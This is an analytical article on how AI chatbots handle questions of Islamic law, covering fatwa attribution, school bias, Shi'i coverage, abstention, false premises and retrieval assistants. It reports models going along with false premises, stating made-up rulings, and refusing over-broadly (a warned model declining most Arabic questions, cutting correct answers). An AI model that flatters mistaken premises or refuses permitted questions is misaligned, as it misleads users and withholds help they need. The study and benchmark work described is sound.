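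Jan (2026), in *Digital Authority and Islamic Legal Reasoning*, compared ChatGPT's answers about yoga with fourteen published fatwas. Because yoga has roots in Hindu worship, scholars disagree over whether Muslims may practise it. The fatwas came from institutions and preachers in countries including Egypt, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and the United States. In June 2025, Jan asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, about each one in plain words, for example what the Indonesian Ulema Council's fatwa on yoga was. Jan counted six answers that matched the real ruling and eight that made it more permissive than it was.

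ChatGPT wrongly reported that the Saudi preacher Assim al-Hakeem allows yoga, and linked to a video in which he forbids it. It supported this with quotations from Muhammad Saeed al-Hakeem, a Shi'i marja' from Najaf with a similar name. It stated that al-Munajjid had never addressed yoga by name, although his fatwa against it had more than 345,000 views. For a Zambian institution that forbids yoga, it cited an unrelated fatwa on cupping as a fertility treatment. In two other cases it denied that a fatwa existed and inferred a permissive position from other bodies' rulings.

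Three of the eight errors are doubtful, however, because Jan's own summaries of the fatwas come close to what ChatGPT said:

| Authority | Jan's summary of its fatwa | ChatGPT's answer, marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dar Al-Ifta, Egypt | Purely physical movement is no violation, but the name "yoga" is forbidden | Purely physical yoga is allowed |
| National Fatwa Council, Malaysia | Muslims should not practise yoga that includes Hindu religious elements | Secular yoga is allowed |
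| IslamWeb, Qatar | Yoga without those elements may be permissible but is not recommended | Yoga without spiritual elements is allowed |

ChatGPT left out important reservations in these three cases but didn't clearly reverse the rulings. If all three count as right, its score rises from six to nine out of fourteen, leaving five clear errors.

The five remaining errors don't necessarily show a preference for leniency, because they all concern authorities who forbid yoga outright, and any wrong answer about such a ban is too permissive. Twelve of ChatGPT's fourteen replies allowed yoga in some form. The other two reported bans by Zakir Naik, a preacher with a very large online following, and South Africa's Muslim Judicial Council. When ChatGPT lacked good information about an authority, it may have given the most widely circulated compromise, that yoga is allowed as exercise but not as worship.

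To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test a subject where the common answer is strict but a few authorities are lenient. Music would work because many well-known fatwas restrict it severely, while the Egyptian-born scholar Yusuf al-Qaradawi permitted much of it. If a model wrongly described al-Qaradawi as forbidding music, it would be drifting towards the familiar view. Wrongly describing strict scholars as allowing it would strengthen the case for a lenient bias.

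Jan named an authority in every question, so the study tests whether ChatGPT attributes rulings correctly, not what it recommends when no authority is named. It also covers only one subject and one model, which OpenAI has since replaced. Even so, a follower of al-Munajjid who asked ChatGPT for his ruling would have received the opposite.

### What could count as neutral

Abdelaal and colleagues treat an even split among the four schools as the absence of bias. This makes sense as a statistical baseline, but it would serve an individual user badly. Suppose a model chose a school at random for every question. The chance that two answers came from the same school would be one in four, and for three answers one in sixteen. GPT-5.1's Hanbali preference barely changes this:

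0.356² + 3 × 0.215² ≈ 0.27

If the model's choices on different questions are independent, which is only roughly true, two of its answers would come from the same school 27% of the time instead of 25%. A model that followed the Maliki school on every question would never mix schools, but it would get the worst possible score for bias.

Mixing schools can do harm when the answers concern the same act. A couple might ask a chatbot whether the bride's father has to agree, and get the Hanafi answer that an adult woman may contract her own marriage. The next day they ask whether witnesses must be present at the contract, and get the Maliki answer that the witnesses may come later, as long as they do so before the couple live together. They marry with neither guardian nor witnesses. The Hanafi school rejects the marriage because two witnesses must attend the contract, and the Maliki school rejects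 it because there was no guardian. Both answers were accurate, and the couple had no reason to suspect a problem.

Most combinations of rulings from different schools are harmless, because the schools agree or the rulings concern unrelated matters. Jurists disagree about how firmly a layperson must keep to one school. According to a common maxim, laypeople have no school and follow that of their mufti. On that view, a Moroccan who takes a single Hanbali answer in good faith has done nothing wrong. But this reasoning depends on a mufti who answers from a consistent position and would notice that the couple asking about witnesses had earlier asked about the father.

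Defaulting to the ruling that most schools hold also has a difficulty. A model that did this would tell every woman that she needs a guardian to marry. Only the Hanafi school disagrees, but it probably has more followers than any other school, so the view of most schools may not be the view of most Muslims.

Following the most cautious ruling works well for many acts of worship. Someone who wipes the whole head during ablution satisfies all four schools on that point, and jurists have long recommended avoiding disputes this way. Caution gives no clear answer when a husband has spoken words that end a marriage in one school but not in another. If the wife remarries, she may still be married to him, and if she stays, she may be living with a man who is no longer her husband.

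A model might also guess the school from the user's language or country. Turkish suggests the Hanafi school and Indonesian the Shafi'i, but Arabic gives little indication and English gives none. A country's law can also differ from the traditional rulings of its main school. Morocco is a Maliki country, and the Maliki school traditionally requires a guardian to contract a woman's marriage, but since 2004 Morocco's family code has let adult women contract their own.

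The alternative is for a model to have no default and either name the school it follows or set out several. Some Malaysian scholars recommend this, according to Elmahjub and colleagues. It tells users that a choice exists, though comparing schools is among the tasks models do worst. A finding of "bias" means only that a model departs from whichever baseline the researchers adopted.

### The missing Shi'i schools

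A chatbot that follows any of the four Sunni schools will tell a user who asks how to perform ablution to wash the feet. Twelver Shi'is wipe them, and under Twelver law washing them makes the ablution invalid. A Twelver who followed the chatbot's answer would therefore pray without a valid ablution, possibly for years. The two tests that compare models school by school could not detect this problem because they cover only the four Sunni schools. Abdelaal and colleagues acknowledge the gap, estimate that it leaves out about 15% of the world's Muslims, and plan to add Shi'i law.

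The test by Elmahjub and colleagues has the broadest coverage. Seven of its 38 source books are Shi'i, four of them Twelver and three Zaydi. (One of the paper's tables lists three Shi'i schools, apparently by counting the Zahiri school, which is Sunni.) The main results are scored by task, not by school, so they do not show whether GPT-5 does as well on Twelver law as on Hanafi law. The team attributes the small number of Shi'i books partly to a shortage of digital texts. That reason is less convincing for Twelver law, given the decades of digitising in Qom.

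Elmahjub and colleagues also warn that collections of fatwas from a single source could create a "legal monoculture" in models trained on them. Tests could have the same effect. If developers tune their models to raise scores on Sunni questions, the models may improve for Sunnis while nobody notices how well they answer everyone else.

*FarsEval-PKBETS* (Shamsfard, Saaberi and colleagues, 2025), from Tehran, is a rare test whose religious questions give particular attention to Shi'i Islam. It has 4,000 questions in Persian, of which 100 concern religion. These cover both law and belief, and some test for prejudice against other sects and religions. Seventy of the 100 require a written answer. The three models tested, all now old, gave fully correct answers to fewer than half of the 4,000 questions on average. That figure also covers medicine, grammar and poetry, so it is a poor measure of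 how well they answer religious questions. A hundred questions would give only a rough score, and Persian results may not hold for Shi'is who ask in Arabic or Urdu.

Adding a fifth option labelled "Ja'fari" to the existing questions would not be enough, because Twelvers follow particular jurists (marja's), who differ among themselves. Al-Khu'i taught that when people see the new moon in one country, the month also begins in other countries that share part of that night. Al-Sistani generally requires that the moon be visible from the believer's own region. Two neighbours in Najaf could therefore correctly end Ramadan on different days, and a test that recorded only one "Shi'i" answer would mark one of them wrong.

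## Recognising when not to answer

A model that is accurate on Hanafi law but not on Twelver law could still be safe for a Twelver if it replied "I don't know" to questions it could not answer reliably. Muslim jurists have long valued that reply. Atif and colleagues quote a maxim popular among them that whoever says "I don't know" has amassed half of knowledge. Al-Nawawi relays a report that Malik ibn Anas was asked 48 questions and answered 32 of them by saying he did not know.

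Coverage is the share of questions a person or model answers, and accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct. Malik answered 16 of 48 questions, so his coverage was a third. Neither measure means much alone, because a model can reach full coverage by guessing, or perfect accuracy by answering one easy question and declining the rest. Abstention, or declining to answer for lack of knowledge, always lowers coverage, so it is useful only if most of the answers it removes would have been wrong.

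### Uncertain law and uncertain knowledge

Jurists call a ruling certain (*qat'i*) if its source is authentic beyond doubt and allows only one reading. The duty to fast in Ramadan is an example. A ruling is probable (*zanni*), as most in fiqh are, if either the source or its meaning leaves room for doubt. The verse that tells believers to wipe their heads during ablution is undoubtedly authentic, but it does not specify how much of the head, so the Shafi'i rule of a few hairs and the Hanafi rule of a quarter are both probable.

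A model should not say "I don't know" just because a ruling is only probable. If it did, it would answer almost nothing. A jurist can be sure that the Hanafi school requires wiping a quarter of the head in ablution and still consider that ruling only probable. Users need to know both how reliable the model is about a school's teaching and how certain jurists consider the ruling.

*Failure Modes for Large Language Models in Islamic Legal Reasoning*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, sorts models' failures into six categories. Each category pairs a concept from classical jurisprudence with a known type of machine-learning failure, and the paper derives criteria for testing each one. It draws on features of fiqh including chains of transmission, schools of law, scholarly authority and grades of certainty.

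The grades of certainty resemble calibration in language models. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it rates as 80% likely are right. The resemblance is limited because researchers can check calibration by counting how often a model correctly reports what the Hanafi school teaches, but nobody can count how often a probable ruling matches God's ruling.

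### How sure is sure enough

Suppose a wrong answer does *w* times as much harm as no answer, and a model has a probability *p* of being right. Answering does less harm on average than declining if

(1 − p) × w < 1, or p > 1 − 1/w

If a wrong answer is exactly as harmful as no answer, the model should always answer, however unsure it is. If a wrong answer is twice as harmful, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. If it is ten times as harmful, which seems a modest estimate for a question about divorce, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure.

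Many tests give no marks for either a wrong answer or declining to answer, which in effect treats the two as equally harmful. Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues (2026) tried to improve on this in *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering*, using 3,810 questions in Arabic and English and marking each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. But their main published figure is still the share of correct answers, which a model that doesn't know the answer can raise only by guessing. Fanar-2-27B, the best of the 15 small and mid-sized models they tested without search, got 48% right, so it had good reason to decline often.

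Bhatia and colleagues kept only questions with a single answer based on the texts, so their test cannot show whether a model notices that the schools disagree. They also cite research in which longer reasoning did not reliably tie answers to evidence and sometimes increased overconfident errors, so it may not make a model more cautious.

### Forty-eight questions and a threat of jail

Atif and colleagues tested whether a warning would make models decline to answer when unsure. They used a tenth of FiqhQA, with 12 questions for each of the four Sunni schools, or 48 in each language. If every school had the same 12 questions, the sample contained only 12 different questions in each language.

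The basic prompt told the model to say "I don't know" if it had the slightest suspicion that it might not know, "or you will go to jail". The strict prompt added that the developer would be imprisoned and fined for any mistake, and that the model should answer only if it was extremely confident. The team took the prompts from an earlier study and strengthened them because the originals rarely led to the model abstaining.

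| Model, language and prompt | Declined | Right | Wrong | Right, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Arabic, basic | 90% | 9% | 1% | 90% |
| GPT-4o, Arabic, strict | 38% | 32% | 30% | 52% |
| GPT-4o, English, basic | 0% | 56% | 45% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, English, basic | 20% | 45% | 40% | 53% |
| Fanar, English, basic | 25% | 27% | 48% | 36% |
| Fanar, English, strict | 4% | 42% | 54% | 44% |

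The last column, the 32% for GPT-4o in Arabic and the 27% for Fanar are calculated from the other columns. Atif and colleagues' figures are approximate, and two rows add up to more than 100%.

Elmahjub and colleagues cite Gemini's result in Arabic as evidence that declining can keep errors to a minimum. But if Gemini declined 90% of 48 questions, it answered only about five:

48 × 0.10 = 4.8

One wrong answer out of 48 would be 2%, so the reported 1% would be half a question. Gemini probably got four or five of its five answers right. Four out of five is compatible with a true accuracy between about 28% and 99%, so the result is very weak evidence of how well Gemini chose which questions to answer.

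The warning also reduced the number of questions Gemini answered correctly. In the main test, without the warning, 26% of its Arabic answers were fully correct, which would be 12 or 13 out of 48. With the warning, it answered about four correctly. If the sample was typical, the warning suppressed at least two thirds of the answers that Gemini would have got right.

Gemini declined 90% of the questions in Arabic but only 20% in English. Its accuracy could not have been that much lower in Arabic, since it had given fully correct answers to only 41% of the questions in English. The warning seems to have made Gemini decline questions in Arabic generally, instead of helping it to identify the ones it would get wrong.

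In English, declining brought little benefit. Gemini declined a fifth of the questions and was still no more accurate on the rest than GPT-4o was on the whole set. Fanar declined about 12 questions after the basic warning but only two after the strict one, which was meant to make it decline more. GPT-4o's 45% error rate can't be compared directly with the 17% of wrong answers in the main test, because answers here were marked only as right or wrong. Many partly correct answers must therefore have counted as wrong.

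### Models that almost never decline

The sample prompt in Elmahjub and colleagues' paper contains no warning. None of the nine models they tested on IslamicLegalBench had an average abstention rate as high as 4%, although even the best model often fell short of a fully correct answer. Without worked examples, Grok-4 and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, answered all 718 questions.

When given worked examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to answer more often than any other model, on 27 questions (3.66%). Its choice of questions was sensible, since 22 of the 27 were about whether an author mentions another jurist's view, and whose, and every model did badly on that task. GPT-5 declined only one of the task's 83 questions.

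| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 22 | 1 |
| Fully right | 29 | 39 |
| Hallucinated, by the study's definition | 20 | 34 |
| Partly right without hallucination | 12 | 9 |
| Fully right, as a share of answers given | 48% | 48% |

Claude gave 10 fewer right answers than GPT-5, but also 14 fewer hallucinated ones. If partly right answers do no harm, Claude's caution is better under the formula above as long as a hallucinated answer is more than 1.5 times as harmful as a refusal, which it surely is in religious law.

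The paper also states that open models declined slightly more often than closed ones, at 4.38% against 3.37% on average. In its table, however, the closed models declined more often, averaging about 1.2% against about 0.6% for the open models, though both rates are tiny.

### Questions with a mistake inside

Sometimes a model should correct a question instead of answering it. Elmahjub and colleagues wrote 51 questions that each contain a false premise. One is about how a "major Maliki work" organises the law, but the book is Hanafi. Another includes the claim that al-Kasani wrote *al-Mabsut* in the twentieth century, but al-Sarakhsi wrote it in the eleventh. A third is about what happens if only three male witnesses attend a marriage, on the premise that four are needed, but the usual number is two.

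| Model | Accepted without worked examples, of 51 | Accepted with worked examples, of 51 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 (6%) | 4 (8%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 (10%) | 4 (8%) |
| GPT-5 | 9 (18%) | 9 (18%) |
| Grok-4 | 6 (12%) | 13 (25%) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 23 (45%) | 21 (41%) |
| Qwen3 235B | 20 (39%) | 24 (47%) |
| DeepSeek R1 | 26 (51%) | 31 (61%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 (75%) | 37 (73%) |
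| GPT-OSS-120B | 41 (80%) | 44 (86%) |

According to the paper's abstract, six of the nine models accepted more than 40% of the false premises, but in the table only five did so with worked examples and four without. Worked examples raised the average acceptance rate from 37% to 41%, but Grok-4 and DeepSeek R1 accounted for 12 of the 16 net additional acceptances.

Elmahjub and colleagues describe the problem as sycophancy, a tendency to go along with whatever the user believes. For the weaker models, ignorance explains much of it. GPT-OSS-120B got only eight of the 48 questions about authors right, and 15 of those 48 had false premises. Even if all eight correct answers were to the 33 ordinary questions, it knew the author of fewer than a quarter of those books, so it would rarely have been able to notice a wrong name. The researchers also report a strong negative correlation (−0.87) between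 accepting false premises and overall performance. Part of that correlation arises because the 51 false-premise questions also count towards four of the 13 tasks in the overall score.

Only six of the 51 questions are about the conditions of a legal act, and the other 45 are about a book's school, author or date. One of the six states that Abu Hanifa set eight conditions for a salam contract and asks for the list. Llama 4 Maverick listed eight. The answer key lists six and the *Hidaya* lists seven, so a model that corrected the number to seven would have rejected the premise but still disagreed with the key.

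The results are therefore weak evidence about the mistakes ordinary users make, which are seldom about who wrote a manual. Many of users' assumptions are also true in one school and false in another. Someone might ask, "Since my nosebleed broke my ablution, do I have to repeat the prayer?" Flowing blood breaks ablution in the Hanafi school but not in the Shafi'i school. A good reply would explain that the answer depends on the school, without accepting or rejecting the premise.

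### What newer models do when they lack a fact

More recent figures exist for general knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual recall in business, science, health, law and other fields, run by a firm that compares AI models. The firm calculates what it calls a hallucination rate:

rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals)

This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, not among all questions. In fall 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon was next at 11%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was at 51% in September, down from 92% for its predecessor, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Its accuracy rose only modestly, so a developer can make a model guess much less often without teaching it many more facts.

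Knowing more does not make a model more cautious, either. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in the test at 68%. Its net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 46. It must therefore have answered 22% of the questions wrongly, which gives it a hallucination rate of about 69%:

22 / (100 − 68) = 0.69

Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and its 11% rate imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. It gave fewer right answers than Claude, but less than a quarter as many wrong ones. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones is the same as setting *w* to 2 in the earlier formula. For questions about divorce, *w* should be higher, which would widen Gemini's lead.

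The same ranking may not hold for Islamic law, because a model may be more or less careful with scripture than with business facts. The formula also treats partial answers like refusals. It would give GPT-5 a rate of 42% on IslamicLegalBench, although the model declined almost nothing, because so many of its answers were partly correct. Still, the range from 4% to 69% is so wide that a person's choice of chatbot in late 2026 probably affects how often they get a guess.

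### Answering before asking

A model may know the law perfectly and still be unable to answer because the user has left something out. Saying "I don't know" would be misleading in such a case, since the model could find out by asking. Suppose a woman writes, "My husband told me I was divorced. Are we still married?" A mufti would want to know at least the following:

| Question | How the reply can change the ruling |
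|---|---|
| What exactly did he say? | An explicit statement of divorce generally counts whatever he intended. An ambiguous phrase such as "go back to your family" depends on his intention |
| Did he attach a condition? | "You are divorced if you leave the house" normally has no effect unless she leaves |
| Did anyone force him? | A divorce under duress counts in the Hanafi school but not in the other three Sunni schools |
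| How angry was he? | It does not count if he was too angry to know what he was saying |
| Has he divorced her before? | After a third divorce he cannot take her back unless she has since married another man and that marriage has ended |
| Had they consummated the marriage? | If not, a single divorce ends it at once, with no waiting period |
| Was she menstruating, and who heard him? | In Twelver law a divorce is normally void during menstruation, and always void without two upright male witnesses. The Sunni schools count it in both cases |
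| How long ago was it, and have they slept together since? | After a first or second divorce he can take her back during the waiting period. In the Hanafi school, sleeping with her is enough |

The mufti would also have to learn which school or jurist she follows. If each row had only two possible replies, there would be 2⁸ = 256 combinations, too many for one answer to cover. Al-Nawawi advises stating the facts that an answer assumes, which works well when one or two facts matter but not when there are this many.

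Asking questions in the right order narrows the case quickly. If the woman is a Twelver and nobody else was in the room, there was no divorce, and the other rows no longer matter. If she is a Hanafi, the presence of witnesses is irrelevant, and the most urgent question is whether this was the third time. To ask these questions, a model needs to know the law well enough to identify which missing fact could change the ruling.

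Atif and colleagues write that abstaining is not enough in complex areas such as finance, and that a competent system must identify gaps in a question and ask about them. Neither their study nor any other study of Islamic law described so far tested whether models do this. IslamicLegalBench, for instance, marks a single reply to each question.

Some marking schemes discourage models from asking clarifying questions. *SAHM* (2026), a test of financial and sharia reasoning in Arabic, uses a language model to mark each answer out of ten against a reference fatwa. One of the ten marks is for answering the question directly in a form suitable for a fatwa. A reply that asked which kind of contract the user had signed would lose that mark and most of the others, because it would contain no ruling. Training a model to score highly on this test would therefore train it not to ask, though it could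 still score well by stating what its answer depends on, because the scheme rewards conditions and exceptions.

A calculator that requires the user to enter the facts first avoids the difficulty, but *Fanar-Sadiq* warns that its system may mistakenly send a question that needs a calculation to its free-text component. The user would then get an answer without having to enter any facts.

Researchers could directly test whether a model asks for missing facts. They could take real questions put to muftis, remove one decisive fact from each, and have a program play the questioner and reveal the fact only if the model asks for it. They would also need to include complete questions, so that a model could not do well by always asking for more information. The score would count decisive facts found, needless questions asked and final rulings that match the mufti's.

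### The cost of refusing

A model that declined every question would never give a wrong ruling, but its users would go to another chatbot, possibly one that guesses more. Declining can also harm someone who needs an answer soon, such as a woman who takes medicine every six hours and must decide by dawn whether to fast. Without an answer, she may fast even though Islamic law excuses her and her health requires her not to.

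Classical jurists also saw harm in silence. According to a well-known hadith, anyone who is asked for knowledge and conceals it will be bridled with fire on the Day of Judgement. Al-Nawawi held that answering is a communal duty, but that it falls on a particular mufti if there is no other in the area. The maxim that "I do not know" is half of knowledge was meant for people who might otherwise bluff, and it does not excuse those who know the answer from giving it.

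A model can decline to give a ruling and still help. In the divorce case, it could explain which facts matter, help the woman write them down for a mufti, and advise her not to remarry in the meantime. ‘Ayyad permits using AI to formulate a question for a scholar, which would cover this. If her messages suggest that she is afraid of her husband, the model should first give her a helpline number.

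Caution can also be unfair. Gemini 2.0 Flash declined most questions in Arabic but few in English, which leaves Arabic speakers with fewer answers. A model that declines whenever it cannot answer reliably will refuse Twelvers and Zaydis more often than Hanafis, because its training data probably includes less Twelver and Zaydi law. Refusing is better than giving them Sunni rulings without saying so, but they would still get less help until developers add the missing texts.

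## What searching authentic texts fixes and what it leaves

Retrieval assistants such as Ansari and Fanar-Sadiq search a library of Islamic texts before they answer. In tests, searching greatly improves the accuracy of quotations but improves legal rulings much less.

### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose a user asks Ansari whether eating camel meat breaks ablution. The software works in a loop, which Kadous and colleagues describe from its code:

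1. The program sends the question and the earlier conversation to a language model, currently one of Google's Gemini models, with descriptions of four search tools.
2. The model either answers or requests a search. Here it might ask the hadith tool for reports about camel meat and ablution.
3. The tool passes the request to an outside search service, which returns passages with their collection, number and grade. It would probably find a report in Muslim's collection, one of the six main Sunni ones, in which the Prophet tells a man to perform ablution after eating camel meat.
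4. The model reads the passages and chooses again. It can answer now or run another search, for example in the fiqh encyclopedia.
5. When the model writes an answer instead of another request, the program sends it to the user with the references.

The fourth step matters most in this case. The Hanbali school requires ablution after eating camel meat because of that hadith. In the main position of the other three Sunni schools, ablution is not required, partly because another companion reported that the Prophet later stopped performing it after eating cooked food. If the model answers straight after the hadith search, the user gets the Hanbali ruling with an authentic reference. If it goes on to search the encyclopedia, it should find the disagreement.

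Ansari's model has four search tools, which cover the Qur'an, hadith collections, an 18,000-page encyclopedia of fiqh, and an encyclopedia of commentary on the Qur'an. It can make at most ten searches per question, and no more than three in a row with the same tool. After that it has to answer from what it has found. These limits control the cost, about ten US cents for a typical conversation.

Under its system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every question, the model may cite only what a search of these texts has returned, must not attribute a view to a scholar without a specific reference, and should admit uncertainty about a hadith. The developers publish the prompt, so anyone can read the religious policy behind the answers.

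Kadous and colleagues say that Ansari can assert only what its library supports. In practice this depends on the model following its instructions, because the model decides whether to search at all. About 65% of Ansari's answers cite primary sources. Many of the rest may be replies to greetings or drafts of sermons, but some could be legal answers.

### Sorting the question first

Fanar-Sadiq first sorts each question into one of nine types. A request for verse 2:255 goes to a database that returns the stored text, so the model doesn't have to reproduce it from memory. Questions about prayer times go to an astronomical calculation, and those about inheritance and zakat go to the calculators. If a user asks how many verses a part of the Qur'an has, a small model turns the question into a database query. According to *Fanar-Sadiq*, this gave the right count for 70 of 74 questions when the model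 was also given five similar examples.

For a legal question, the system retrieves up to 12 documents from more than 50,000, including classical law books and recent fatwas. The model is instructed to state the scope of the ruling, keep the ruling separate from the evidence, and rank the Qur'an above sound hadith, consensus and analogy. It puts a numbered tag beside each claim, and a program matches the tag to the document with that number. *Fanar 2.0* (2026), a report on the wider platform, puts the size of the Islamic library at over two million documents. It also describes a separate search of more than 51,000 hadith that checks the wording of the results.

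Matching a tag to a document proves only that the system retrieved the document. If the model wrote that camel meat has no effect on ablution and tagged the hadith in Muslim's collection, the tag would match even though the hadith supports the opposite ruling. The paper describes no step that checks whether the cited passage supports the ruling.

### Ansari's scores and the model underneath

In May 2026 Ansari led the public ranking of IslamicMMLU, the large multiple-choice test by Abdelaal and colleagues. Ansari's average was 0.4 points higher than that of Gemini 3 Flash, which had no search tools.

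| | Qur'an | Hadith | Fiqh | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari | 99.5% | 95.8% | 87.2% | 94.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash alone | 99.3% | 93.0% | 89.1% | 93.8% |

Ansari's lead comes almost entirely from hadith. On fiqh, the subject that matters most for rulings, it scored 1.9 points lower. Each subject has thousands of questions, so chance is unlikely to explain either gap. But Ansari's recent versions also run on newer Gemini models, and Kadous and colleagues do not report how those models score without the tools, so it is unclear from the table how much searching contributed.

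Ansari's developers wrote the paper that reports these results. Elmahjub and colleagues, who created the legal test IslamicLegalBench, ran Ansari through it, so that result is more independent. Ansari answered 64.5% correctly, slightly less than GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without search. Its hallucination rate, which under this test's rules counts every wrong answer, was 21.4%, against 21.3% for GPT-5 and 19.2% for Claude. The table groups the 13 tasks by the difficulty level the test's legal expert assigned. The group averages for GPT-5 and Claude are calculated from their published task scores.

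| What the questions ask for | Ansari | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about books, their authors and their contents | 78.4% | 76.5% | 74.4% |
| Conditions, distinctions between rules, articles of a code | 43.6% | 54.0% | 45.7% |
| Reasons, new cases, comparisons, legal maxims | 59.4% | 64.6% | 67.4% |
| All 13 tasks | 64.5% | 67.7% | 65.6% |

Ansari did worst on the middle group of questions, where a search ought to help most because a person would look up a list of conditions or the wording of an article. Most of these questions test exact knowledge of a text, although Kadous and colleagues explain the low score by describing them as nuanced legal reasoning rather than retrieval.

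A more likely explanation is that Ansari was searching the wrong books. One test question, for instance, is about the conditions on a particular page of al-Quduri's Hanafi manual, while Ansari's main legal source is an encyclopedia that summarises the schools. The fiqh questions in IslamicMMLU also come from a book outside Ansari's library. The middle group has only 112 questions, so part of the ten-point gap with GPT-5 could be chance, but the results show no sign that searching helped.

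Ansari's best result was on questions containing a false premise. It challenged 49 of the 51 premises (96.1%), compared with 42 for GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each challenged 47 without search, only two fewer than Ansari. An earlier Ansari built on a Claude model accepted five of the premises (9.8%), while Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone accepted four. The improvement between the two versions probably came from the change of model. Most of these questions are about books and their authors, not religious practice.

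That earlier version answered 66.9% of the legal test correctly. Changing the base model therefore moved the overall score by more than two points, about the same as the gap between Ansari and its unaided rivals.

In a separate check during Ramadan, people rated Ansari's answers to 34 questions at 4.41 out of 5 on average and found no hallucinations. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. If *h* is the true rate of hallucinated answers, the chance of seeing none in 34 is (1 − *h*)³⁴, which falls below 5% only when *h* exceeds about 8%. An assistant that invented something in one answer out of 15 would still have about a 10% chance of showing no hallucinations in this check.

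### One model with and without a library

Abdelaal and colleagues tested both Fanar-Sadiq and the plain Fanar model, which gives a closer comparison.

| Task | Fanar | Fanar-Sadiq |
|---|---|---|
| Match a verse number to its text | 39.9% | 93.2% |
| Fill in a missing word in a hadith | 79.9% | 97.6% |
| Name the collection a hadith comes from | 62.3% | 62.8% |
| Choose the chapter it belongs to | 83.7% | 83.7% |
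| Grade its authenticity | 40.1% | 47.4% |
| All fiqh questions | 74.5% | 77.4% |

The large gains are in exact wording. Fanar-Sadiq nearly always supplied the missing word, so it must often have found the right hadith, but this did not help it name the collection. Perhaps many of the passages came from later works that quote a hadith without naming its collection. Its score on grading remained below half.

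The gain of 2.9 points on fiqh may be an underestimate. Abdelaal and colleagues also tested another plain Fanar model, with 27 billion parameters, which scored 59.5% on fiqh. They do not say which model Fanar-Sadiq used. If it used the 27-billion-parameter model, the gain on fiqh was about 18 points, still far smaller than the gain of nearly 59 points on matching verses.

In tests by its own developers, Fanar-Sadiq also improved on the accuracy of the 27-billion-parameter model, from 48.2% to 65.4% on short factual questions and from 44.5% to 65.1% on fatwa-style questions. Gemini 3 Pro, without search, scored 56.6% and 67.0% on the same two sets. A library can thus help a modest model perform about as well as a much stronger one. The developers did not give Gemini the same library, so the comparison doesn't show how much a strong model would gain from it.

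The January 2026 study by Bhatia and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of search. The team gave models a library of only the Qur'an's 6,236 verses and tested two ways of searching it. In the simpler one, a program searches once and gives the model the five verses most similar to the question. In the other, called agentic retrieval, the model runs its own searches, reads individual verses and can search again before answering.

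| Setup | Qwen3-4B | Fanar-2-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 21.9% | 48.7% |
| After further training on Islamic texts | 30.8% | not trained further |
| With one search | 38.9% | 51.5% |
| With repeated searches | 48.9% | 57.3% |

For Qwen3-4B, a small general model, one search added eight points and repeated searching added another ten. Fanar, which scored higher without searching, gained about three and then six. Repeated searching also nearly closed Qwen's gap between languages. Without searching, it answered 15.8% of the questions correctly in Arabic and 27.9% in English, but with repeated searches it scored 49.6% and 48.2%. Fanar's results moved the other way, and it finished nearly six points higher in English.

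These gains are surprisingly large given what the library contains. Over a quarter of the questions concern inheritance, another 17% concern jurisprudence and 11% concern the Prophet's life, and the Qur'an lacks many of the details needed to answer them. The agentic setup also gave the model an extra turn to answer, and the team did not test an extra turn without search tools. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra turn rather than the search.

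Some of the improvement also came from the model answering more often. Bhatia and colleagues counted 36 questions that the model answered correctly with repeated searching but not with one search. With one search, it had declined 24 of them and answered 12 wrongly. The paper does not report how many questions the model got right with one search and wrong with several. Repeated searching also took longer, 3.45 seconds on average instead of 0.52.

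### What the search covers

*Ethical AI in Islamic Studies*, a blog post by Holm for the Berlin research centre ZMO, compares three general chatbots with Usul.ai, an assistant that searches large libraries of Islamic texts. Holm asked each one three questions and scored every answer from 0 to 3. Usul.ai got 8 out of 9, DeepSeek 6, ChatGPT 4 and Mistral's Le Chat 2.

One question was whether Islamic law lets non-Muslims in a Muslim-majority country drink alcohol. ChatGPT answered yes under certain conditions and DeepSeek answered no, and both cited *al-Mughni*, a legal work by the Hanbali jurist Ibn Qudama. The chatbots may have been answering different questions, because a jurist can hold that an act is forbidden to non-Muslims and also that the authorities should not interfere. Usul.ai came closer to this distinction when it answered that non-Muslims are generally not permitted to drink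 but can do so in private. A user who saw only the book's title could not have told which chatbot had represented it correctly.

Another question was whether the Prophet said "Seek knowledge even unto China". All four systems replied that the saying was weak or not authentic. ChatGPT placed it in al-Khatib al-Baghdadi's *History of Baghdad*, which records it in one of its many biographies of scholars, though earlier books also contain it. Holm marked ChatGPT down for this reference, reasoning that the book is about the city. Full marks for the answer would have raised ChatGPT to only 6 points, so Usul.ai would still have come first.

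With three questions and one scorer, the exact ranking means little. The test also doesn't cleanly compare systems with and without search, because Le Chat, which came last, cited Reddit and religious blogs and so had apparently searched the web. The sources a system searches may matter as much as whether it searches at all. Specialist research tools can have the same problem. Islamic Law Blog's *The Book and AI, Part 2* (2025) found that AI research agents covered almost every system of law except Islamic law, and often answered questions about it with generalities and inaccuracies.

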